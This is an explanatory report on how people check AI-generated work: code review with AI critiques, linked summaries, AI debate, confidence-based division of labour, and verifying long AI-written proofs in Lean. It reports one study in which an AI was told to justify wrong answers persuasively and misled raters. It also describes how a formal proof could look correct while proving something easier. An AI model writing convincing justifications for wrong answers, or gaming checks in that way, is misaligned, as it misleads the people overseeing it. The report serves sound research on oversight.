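Most developers preferred to start with the overview, particularly when a pull request was large or the code was unfamiliar. Some preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code well. One worried about focusing on the assistant's suggestions and missing something else. This developer proposed reading a summary first, then looking for problems alone, and only then asking the AI whether there were any more. That order would orient the reviewer without letting the AI's suggestions direct the first search.

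Aðalsteinsson and colleagues did not measure how many errors anyone found. The overview contained both a summary and suspected problems, so it is unclear which the developers valued.

### Summaries with links to the source

If each part of a summary links to the passage it came from, a reader can check a doubtful claim without searching the whole text. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested this with AI summaries of medical notes. When readers pointed at a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note lit up beside it.

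The analysis included 20 people, many of them members of a patient and family advisory council. They answered questions about eight notes, with links for half of them. Four of the summaries contained real errors that GPT-4 had made, and medical experts had checked the other four.

| Summary | Correct answers without links | Correct answers with links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained errors | 12.5% | 70% |
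| Checked by experts | 75% | 90% |

Readers with links also answered faster, taking an average of 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9 on questions about the summaries with errors, and 1.4 instead of 2.5 across all eight questions. Accuracy improved greatly for the summaries with errors, but the improvement for the checked summaries was not statistically significant. Readers were about as confident without links as with them, so people who were wrong seven times out of eight did not seem to realise it.

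A rater will probably benefit less. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote questions that required readers to resolve a conflict between the summary and the note, which drew attention to the error in the summary, and raters don't get that help. The notes were also only about 300 words long. Links can't reveal something important that the summary leaves out unless the reader also looks for passages without links.

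The links need checking too, because a wrong link can make an unsupported claim look supported. Of 159 links that experts examined, 129 were correct, 18 were slightly inaccurate and 12 were wrong. Experts needed 10 to 25 minutes to check one short summary and its links against the note. At that rate, doing the same for a 30,000-word report would take 17 to 42 hours, much longer than reading it.

Links may also lead raters to read only the linked passages. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared reading selected passages with having the whole text. Members of the public judged AI answers about details in popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group of 54 people had the full article, and another had only the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words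 with the answer.

People given the selected paragraphs took 33 seconds per answer, while those given the full article took 46. Overall accuracy was similar, at 83% with the paragraphs and 86% with the article. The averages imply that people with the paragraphs caught slightly more of the wrong answers (roughly 81%, against 74%) but also rejected more of the correct ones (16%, against 9%). They may have rejected answers they could not confirm from the paragraphs. A third group, given AI-written explanations instead, accepted far more wrong answers.

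The full article seemed to help more than the selected paragraphs when answers were lists or summaries, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of what a rater has to judge in a research report also consists of lists or summaries, and the evidence for them may be spread over many more pages than in a news article.

A link from a summary to a report lets the rater check the summary, but to check the report, the rater needs links from its claims to their sources. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a tool that takes an AI answer with citations, breaks it into claims, and shows excerpts from the cited papers that support or contradict each claim. Readers can also open excerpts from the papers that those sources cite.

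When people used the tool to revise a claim, independent graders rated their revisions higher on five of six measures of quality than revisions made with a simpler interface. The exception was the amount of evidence. The study did not test whether people found more errors. The tool takes its excerpts only from papers that the answer cites and the works those papers draw on, so a rater could check every link and still not learn of a contrary study that the AI had ignored.

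## Do AI-written critiques and evidence make raters more accurate?

A second AI can search for studies that the first one ignored, or critique the first one's output. But the second AI can also make mistakes, so raters risk accepting its help when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting or ignoring it when it is right (under-reliance).

### OpenAI's early critique models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the researchers' measurements suggested that even large models might have relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques, so a critique that lists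 no flaws is weak evidence that the summary has none.

After the work on summaries, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then compared several critiques of the edited code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell which critiques had found them.

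The researchers also asked contractors to review code without AI help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the libraries the code used.

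However, the AI critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the human ones. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT, but the rate was still high. A longer critique was more likely to include a real bug and also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

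score + w × number of passages criticised

The score is another model's estimate of how highly a contractor would rate the critique. A larger w favours longer critiques, which increases sensitivity but also false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for raters.

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The resulting critiques covered the serious problems much better than those people wrote alone, but no better than CriticGPT's own. They also contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's. Contractors often deleted comments and added them less often, so they mostly contributed by removing false alarms.

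CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without a critique, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The difference may exaggerate the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some raters may have believed in a problem that did not exist. Raters also had to spend time on the roughly three quarters of critiques that did not lead to a much lower rating.

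GPT-4 is now an old model, and current models find many more bugs. The experiments also used short code samples and did not cover bugs spread across many lines.

### Starting a code review from an AI's review

In OpenAI's experiments, people who started from an AI critique added little to it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined this more closely in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They had 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, complete 72 reviews of programs ranging from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs. Most were defects that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were bugs that made the program behave wrongly.

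Developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a ChatGPT review they could edit. The final third started from a review that listed every planted problem. The developers believed an AI had found these problems, but the researchers had supplied them to simulate a much better future tool.

| | No review to start from | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
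| Planted problems in a typical final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of problems reported, planted or not | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers who started from them added very few others. Developers who started from nothing typically found half. Those with an AI review mostly commented on the same lines as the AI, while those without one looked in more varied places. This variety is valuable when several people review the same code, because one person may find what another missed.

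The AI-assisted reviews reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were less important. Two other developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, while the extra problems averaged 1.8 when people found them and 1.6 when ChatGPT did. For example, ChatGPT suggested adding comments to code that was already quite clear, but missed a serious bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

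Neither kind of review saved a significant amount of time. Even with the complete review, developers had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. They were also no more confident in their reviews than developers without help. The complete review contained only real problems, so the experiment can't show whether developers would have rejected false ones.

### When an existing comment helps

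Existing comments don't always narrow a reviewer's search. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli gave 85 developers a code change with three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half saw a previous reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help people find the second similar bug but distract them from the other type.

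For one code change, the comment was about a missing check for empty values, which reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second missing check, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not. For the other change, the comment was about an error in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for. Seeing that comment made no significant difference.

The comments also did not significantly reduce detection of the other type of bug. In the first change, 67% of developers (14 of 21) found it with the comment and 82% (14 of 17) found it without. A drop this large would matter if it were real, and 38 developers are too few to rule it out. In the second change, the rates were closer, at 59% with the comment and 64% without.

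These results may differ from Tufano and colleagues' because Spadini and colleagues showed developers a single comment and asked them to continue the review. A list of nine problems looks much more like a finished review, so people may assume that someone has already searched everywhere. This suggests using an AI to name a kind of error to look for, perhaps with one example, before the rater starts. In the experiment on security flaws, a one-sentence instruction about what to look for had a similar benefit.

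### Explaining a recommendation to accept or reject code

An AI review may also recommend whether to accept the code. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting such a recommendation. The 34 participants, about half of them professional developers, each judged nine small changes to Python programs. They saw either the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a list of reasons, or the recommendation and reasons with further explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

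| What participants saw | Trust (1 to 5) | Followed the recommendation | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.4 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| With reasons | 3.8 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| With reasons and detailed explanations | 4.0 | 77% | 166 seconds |

The recommendation always matched the software project's actual decision, so following it counted as correct. By that standard, participants were significantly more accurate when they saw reasons than when they saw the recommendation alone. They trusted the most detailed version most, but followed its recommendation less often than that of the version with reasons alone. That difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The times did not differ significantly either.

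Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to disagree with. One participant overruled the AI because its arguments seemed to contradict its recommendation. Such scrutiny helps when an AI is wrong, but here it led people away from the right answer.

The study therefore can't show whether explanations protect people from bad advice or make it more convincing. It also had no group without AI help, and a randomisation error paired some code changes with some versions more often than intended.

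### Dividing the work by AI confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both good and bad advice. Their main test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Less specialised raters, recruited online, then judged the same sentences using web searches.

The researchers also trained an AI to check each sentence. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and used the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that produced this verdict. For example, if 27 of 30 valid runs produced the verdict that a sentence was accurate, the confidence was 90%.

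| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
| Several raters, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding when its confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters who saw evidence found by the AI | 91.3% |

The AI was better overall but worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Giving these sentences to people therefore improved the total. The AI's accuracy on the other 1,638 sentences works out at about 92.3%, so the combined accuracy was

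(1,638 × 92.3% + 280 × 71.3%) ÷ 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

This method needs a confidence score that reflects how often the AI is right. It also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The AI got about 125 of the 1,638 sentences wrong, so even perfect raters on the other 280 would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

The 62% threshold may also make the result look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose it using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. Another set of sentences might have a different best threshold.

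### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing raters some of the AI's work, each with a separate group, and compared these groups with a tenth that had no aid. The table shows individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
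|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The figure of 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5% on these sentences.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate when the AI was right but much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Quoted evidence helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when the AI was wrong. It was the only aid that significantly improved overall accuracy. Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference.

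This is likely because the AI's evidence was often more useful than its conclusion. A rater who reads a relevant quotation can still reach a different verdict from the AI's, but reading the AI's reasoning for a wrong verdict encourages the rater to make the same mistake. The AI was wrong on about four in ten of the difficult sentences, so raters saw many explanations for wrong verdicts.

Raters who saw a verdict with its confidence score also became less accurate when the AI was wrong, even though the confidence score was never above 62% for these sentences. Showing the verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy on them.

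The final result of 91.3% came from a further round in which raters saw the evidence and the researchers combined their verdicts by majority vote. Earlier participants could return, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may be due to practice. The comparison between separate groups, where evidence raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, is stronger support for the aid itself.

With practice, the average unaided rater improved from judging 75.1% of all the sentences correctly in the first wave of experiments to 82.7% in the third. Combining the AI's verdicts with those of unaided raters now gave 90.3% accuracy. Evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full set of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. An aid that helped beginners may therefore not help experienced raters.

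These raters judged one sentence at a time, not whole outputs. In the first wave they completed about 25 sentences per hour, so one person would need eight hours for a report with 200 sentences to check. Like other sentence-by-sentence methods, this approach would also miss omissions and faulty conclusions. Evidence without a verdict might also help raters find these problems, for example if an AI listed relevant studies that the report does not cite. These experiments did not test that.

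### Explanations for wrong answers

Irons and colleagues' study of science articles produced a similar result. One group checked AI answers against the full article, and another checked them against three selected paragraphs. A third group of 54 people saw an AI-written explanation of each answer and could not open the article.

People given explanations were the fastest, taking 25 seconds per answer, eight fewer than people given the paragraphs. But the published averages imply that they caught only about 41% of the wrong answers, while the other two groups each caught more than 70%.

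Overall accuracy shows little of this difference. It was 81% with explanations, only five points lower than with the full article, because most of the answers were correct and people with explanations accepted nearly all of the correct ones.

People with explanations were as confident in their verdicts as everyone else. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the other groups did. The explanations were particularly harmful for lists and summaries, where those who had them were significantly less accurate than people with the full article.

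The experiment was a hard test for explanations because the researchers told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes pointed out an error anyway. Participants believed that a different AI was checking whether the answers were correct. A critique from an AI that honestly looks for flaws should be less misleading, but a rater who sees only the critique can't easily tell whether the AI was looking for flaws or defending the answer.

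### Letting two AIs argue

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a rater decides which is right. Each AI is meant to expose errors in the other's argument that the rater would have missed.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read three short rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In another condition, a single AI argued for one of the two statements, and participants could ask it questions.

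| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 41% | 58% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but people who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their initial accuracy was below 50% partly because the researchers made sure about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. With only about 100 people in each condition, the difference in final accuracy between the two conditions could be due to chance.

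Combining verdicts improved the results. When the researchers formed groups and weighted each person's vote by their confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. In a separate condition, discussion among participants did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63% after the debate and 62% after they had talked about it. A project that can afford several raters would therefore probably do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them discuss the debate. In the experiments on auditors, by contrast, discussion helped teams find better ideas about possible fraud.

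Jain and colleagues also tested a simple debate, in which raters saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This avoided over-reliance, but raters were 64.9% accurate, slightly less than unaided raters. The display contained twice as much text as any other aid, and raters may have ignored it. The researchers had also not trained their AI to argue for both sides.

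Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate worked better when the AIs could read a text that the judge could not see. The rater of a long report can see all of it but is partly in the judge's position, because few people keep a whole report in mind. A debate about whether one passage contradicts another could direct the rater to both passages. But the debates in this experiment were about single statements, and a 60-page report would need many of them.

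### Why people also ignore good advice

Over-reliance is only half of the problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied how people use an AI's estimates. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements were true or false, with pay based on their performance. An AI based on GPT-4o estimated the probability x that each statement was true.

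A person who simply follows an accurate estimate will be right with probability

max(x, 1 − x)

If the AI gives statements a 95% chance of being true, always answering "true" is right 95% of the time. The researchers compared this with V(x), the share of correct verdicts among people who saw an estimate of x. If people who see an estimate of 95% are right only 88% of the time, it is better to accept the AI's verdict without asking anyone. If people who see an estimate of 60% are right 75% of the time, it is better to let them decide.

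When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had just followed it, almost entirely because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. They gave the AI's estimate roughly the right weight.

At the same time, people made less effort when they saw a confident estimate. Someone might do less research because the AI seems sure, then trust their limited research over the AI's estimate. The reduced effort only slightly affected the quality of their information, so showing the estimate still helped overall.

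The best arrangement was to accept the AI's confident verdicts automatically and give people the uncertain statements along with the AI's estimates. Nearly all of the benefit came from this division of work, as in Jain and colleagues' first experiment, and showing the estimates for the uncertain statements added almost nothing. But when people had to judge every statement, they did significantly better with the estimates than without them. Showing the estimates as three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as showing exact percentages.

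Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People would judge a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and people and the AI together would do only negligibly better than the AI alone. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. It also applies only to true-or-false statements that fact-checkers have already labelled. An AI's confidence is harder to measure when the question is whether a long report is good enough to use.

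The MIT participants relied too little on the AI, while many of DeepMind's raters relied on it too much. The form of the advice may explain the difference. The MIT participants saw only a number, and Gao and colleagues' participants also rejected a third of the correct recommendations that came without reasons. Reasons make people more willing to follow an AI, whether or not it is right. The errors also occurred under different conditions, with the MIT participants underusing the AI when it was confident and DeepMind's raters over-relying on it when it was unsure.

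### Judging before seeing the AI's view

The most obvious safeguard is to have raters record their own verdict before they see the AI's, so that they have to look for errors themselves. Tufano and colleagues and one developer interviewed at WirelessCar suggested this order for code review, but neither study tested it.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments on other tasks in which requiring people to make an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI advice. But people may defend a first verdict simply because it is theirs. The MIT participants already trusted their own information too much, so committing to an answer early could worsen their under-reliance on AI advice.

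This order also loses most of the time a critique could save, because the rater does a full review and then has to check the critique as well. That may be worthwhile for a proof or an important code change, where the critique serves as a second review. For a less important output, a project could ask for only a short first step, such as listing the three claims that seem most doubtful, though that would protect only part of the rater's search from the critique's influence.

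### Warnings, payment and two-sided explanations

Telling people to be careful seems to be a weak safeguard. DeepMind's raters learned in a tutorial that the AI made mistakes, and a warning appeared above each of its outputs. Those who saw its reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them anyway. No group worked without the warnings, so they may have helped a little. Irons and colleagues cite a study in which adding expressions of uncertainty to an AI's answers made people trust the AI less and judge more accurately.

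Bonuses for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged from 61% to 67%, which suggests they tried harder. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than those without aid. Earlier research had found that higher rewards reduce over-reliance, so the effect of rewards may depend on how hard it is to check the AI's advice.

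In other experiments, explanations that argue both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but also increased under-reliance, as Jain and colleagues note. Something similar happened with their own debate display, which raters seem to have mostly disregarded.

How easily a rater can check the advice may matter more than any of these safeguards. Raters showed little over-reliance on AI error marks in short translations, which are easy to check. The green ticks in the study of agent logs were harder to check and may have given people false confidence. A critique of a long report should therefore quote the passage it criticises and the evidence against it, so that the rater can check the complaint without searching for either.

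## What helps a person check a long mathematical proof?

One wrong step in 200 may invalidate a proof, though a research report with the same error rate can still be useful. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Even when a wrong step is easy to repair, someone has to find it first, so checking only a sample of the steps is risky.

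A step can also depend on another many pages away. For example, a lemma on page 3 may cover only positive numbers, but a step on page 40 may apply it to negative ones too.

### How mathematicians and students read proofs

Written proofs leave out many of the reasons for their steps, because a proof that spelled out everything would be impractically long. The reader has to notice each gap, work out the reason the author had in mind, and decide whether it is valid.

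Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged whether six short proofs were valid (*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, 2012). The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs that contained clear mistakes, but the students did not.

Both groups took roughly two minutes per proof. They spent about the same number of seconds on formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, which usually explain what follows from what. Formulae took up 55% of the students' reading time and 45% of the mathematicians'. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were trying to fill in missing reasons.

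The mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs, and split six to six on one of them. Some objected that this proof used properties of the number e with no indication of which definitions it started from. Half of the group may have missed a real flaw, or the two halves may have had different standards for how much an author can leave to the reader. In an earlier study by Weber, eight mathematicians were unanimous on only two of four short proofs.

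In Weber's study, some mathematicians said they first read through a proof quickly to get an overview. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this. On average, half of the mathematicians' reading time had passed before they first looked at a proof's last line. An overview may be unnecessary for such short proofs, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, also found no evidence of skimming when experts read entire research papers. An overview might still help someone check a long proof, but a rater may not get one unless somebody supplies it.

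### Explaining each line to oneself

*Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) tested a training session of about 20 minutes meant to make students read more thoroughly. Students learned to identify the main ideas in each line and to explain the line using earlier parts of the proof or their own knowledge. A booklet from Loughborough University also teaches students to distinguish such explanations from paraphrases and from comments on whether they understand.

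A flawed proof in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) can illustrate the difference between paraphrasing a step and explaining it. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The flawed proof rewrites the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that neither factor can be negative. A reader might paraphrase this as "Neither factor is negative, so the product isn't either," but one who tries to explain why x − 1 can't be negative will soon notice that it is −1 when x is 0.

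In the main experiment, Hodds and colleagues randomly assigned 76 mathematics students to the training or to reading about the history of mathematics. Every student then studied a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers of a certain kind, commented aloud on each line, and took a comprehension test with the proof still in view.

Trained students gave an average of 11.5 explanations, compared with 5.8 in the other group. On the test, the average trained student scored higher than about 83% of untrained students (an effect size of 0.95). The researchers adjusted for how long each student had studied the proof, so the benefit was not just a result of longer study.

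In a second experiment, trained students moved their attention around the proof more often, as mathematicians do. In a third, 15 minutes of training during a lecture also improved comprehension, and the benefit lasted.

These experiments measured understanding, not whether students could find errors. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found that people's eyes moved in almost the same way whether they were reading to judge a proof or to understand it. This is some reason to expect that the training would also help with checking, though similar eye movements don't guarantee similar results. Experts may benefit less because they already look for the missing reasons, but when they are tired, a habit of explaining each line might stop them from accepting steps just because they look familiar.

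Explaining every line may be particularly useful for AI-written proofs, which often hurry through the hardest steps, as First Proof's referees noticed.

### Narrated proofs

Another way to help readers is to give them the explanations. An e-Proof presents a proof as a series of slides, with boxes and arrows that highlight the relevant lines and a recorded explanation of those lines, much like one a lecturer would give.

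Hodds and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roy, Alcock and Inglis compared students who used an e-Proof with students who spent the same time on the ordinary text. The e-Proof students retained less of what they had learned. The researchers suggest that the recorded explanations reduced students' need to come up with their own.

Remembering a proof matters less to a rater who can reread it. But an AI commentary on each step could similarly discourage the rater from working out why the step is valid. The rater might also accept a wrong commentary, as people often accepted wrong AI-written explanations in the study of science articles. A tool might be safer if it hid its explanation until the rater had written their own, though none of these studies tested this.

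### Structured proofs

A structured proof arranges its steps in levels. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport advocates a strict version in which every step is numbered and followed by the earlier steps or assumptions that justify it. If a step is not obvious, the author breaks it into numbered sub-steps, and can break those down further.

A correct proof of the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1 might look like this:

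1. x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x + 1)(x − 1)²
   - 1.1. x³ − x² − x + 1 = x²(x − 1) − (x − 1), by grouping the terms.
   - 1.2. x²(x − 1) − (x − 1) = (x² − 1)(x − 1), by taking out the common factor.
   - 1.3. x² − 1 = (x + 1)(x − 1), by the formula for a difference of two squares.
   - 1.4. Step 1 follows from 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.
2. x + 1 ≥ 0, because the theorem assumes that x ≥ −1.
3. (x − 1)² ≥ 0, because a square is never negative.
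4. The theorem follows from steps 1, 2 and 3.

When a proof is divided into numbered steps and sub-steps, a reader who already believes step 1 can skip its sub-steps, while a reader who doubts it can check them one at a time. Readers also have less to remember, because each step lists exactly what it depends on. If a referee finds a mistake in step 2, the referee can search for "step 2" to see which later steps it affects.

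There is little evidence that this helps readers. Fuller and colleagues tested a related format, proposed by Leron in 1983, which gives the main ideas at the top level and the details below. Hodds and colleagues report that students in that study who read structured proofs summarised the key ideas better than students who read ordinary proofs. They did slightly worse on other aspects of comprehension, but that difference was not significant.

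Leron's format separates some claims from the facts that support them, which may explain the slightly lower comprehension scores. Lamport's references to earlier steps could reduce this problem, but the experiment did not test them, and it did not measure error detection. In a long AI proof, the AI would do the tedious numbering and cross-referencing, but the rater would still have to check that each reference supports the step.

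### How people grade AI-written proofs

Projects that grade AI proofs require different amounts of work from graders. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, judges only marked each proof as correct or incorrect and gave feedback. This simple scheme let them grade more than 5,000 proofs of over 1,000 competition problems. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 90.8% of the time, about as often as human judges did. This implies that people got almost one verdict in ten wrong, even though proofs of competition problems are normally much shorter than research papers.

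First Proof's four verdicts let a grader separate a small gap from a fatal error, but graders may disagree on where the boundary is, as mathematicians in the eye-tracking study disagreed on what a proof can leave out. Graders could probably apply a practical test, such as First Proof's question of whether the repair would need review, more consistently than the word "minor".

An expert can take hours to grade a single proof, but AI can speed up the search for errors in very long proofs. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, proposing a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. Another mathematician had already been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it, according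 to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A suspected error is much easier to assess than 940 pages, because an expert can go straight to the step in question.

### What people still have to check in a formal proof

A formal proof removes most of the need to search for wrong steps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, normally with a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared Lean library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

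Until recently, formal proofs were too laborious for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians also use AI formalization in their everyday work, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how they can check their own papers with a commercial AI model.

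The person's task is then to make sure that the computer has checked the right thing. Buzzard proposes four questions about any AI-written Lean code:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
- Does the code prove exactly that statement?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can largely handle the last three, but the first requires a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

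Lean would accept this as a statement but would never accept a proof of it, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally writes a theorem about all numbers that are both greater and smaller than 5, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, because no such numbers exist. Lean will then correctly accept a proof of it, even though the proof is worthless.

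A theorem's formal statement can be long if Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

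Buzzard considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that this statement is right. If a definition left a group off the list by mistake, the theorem would be false and Lean should reject any proof. But a proof would not reveal every mistake. For example, if the list wrongly included an extra item, the theorem would still be provable because all the right groups would still be on the list.

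Sometimes the code doesn't contain the main theorem, as with about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a rater who saw "includes Lean code" and looked no further would be wrong about what the computer had checked.

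A Lean proof can also depend on an unproved assumption. Its author can add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing argument. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so a rater doesn't have to search the code for either.

### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no version for human readers. According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

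Nobody could have refereed this proof in the usual way, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they answered Buzzard's four questions.

| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
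| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own checker and several independently written ones accepted the exported proof. |

The part a person has to read is very short. In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. A careful reader would ask why the formula has n + 1 and not n. It does because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same convention that makes the short version of Fermat's Last Theorem false. The reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which is easier because many people had used and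 checked it before the proof existed.

The comparison tools check that the code proves the intended statement. Among 17 million lines of code, one file could redefine a familiar term so that a statement looks right but means something easier to prove. To rule this out, the community wrote the statement in a new file that used only Mathlib, and the tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

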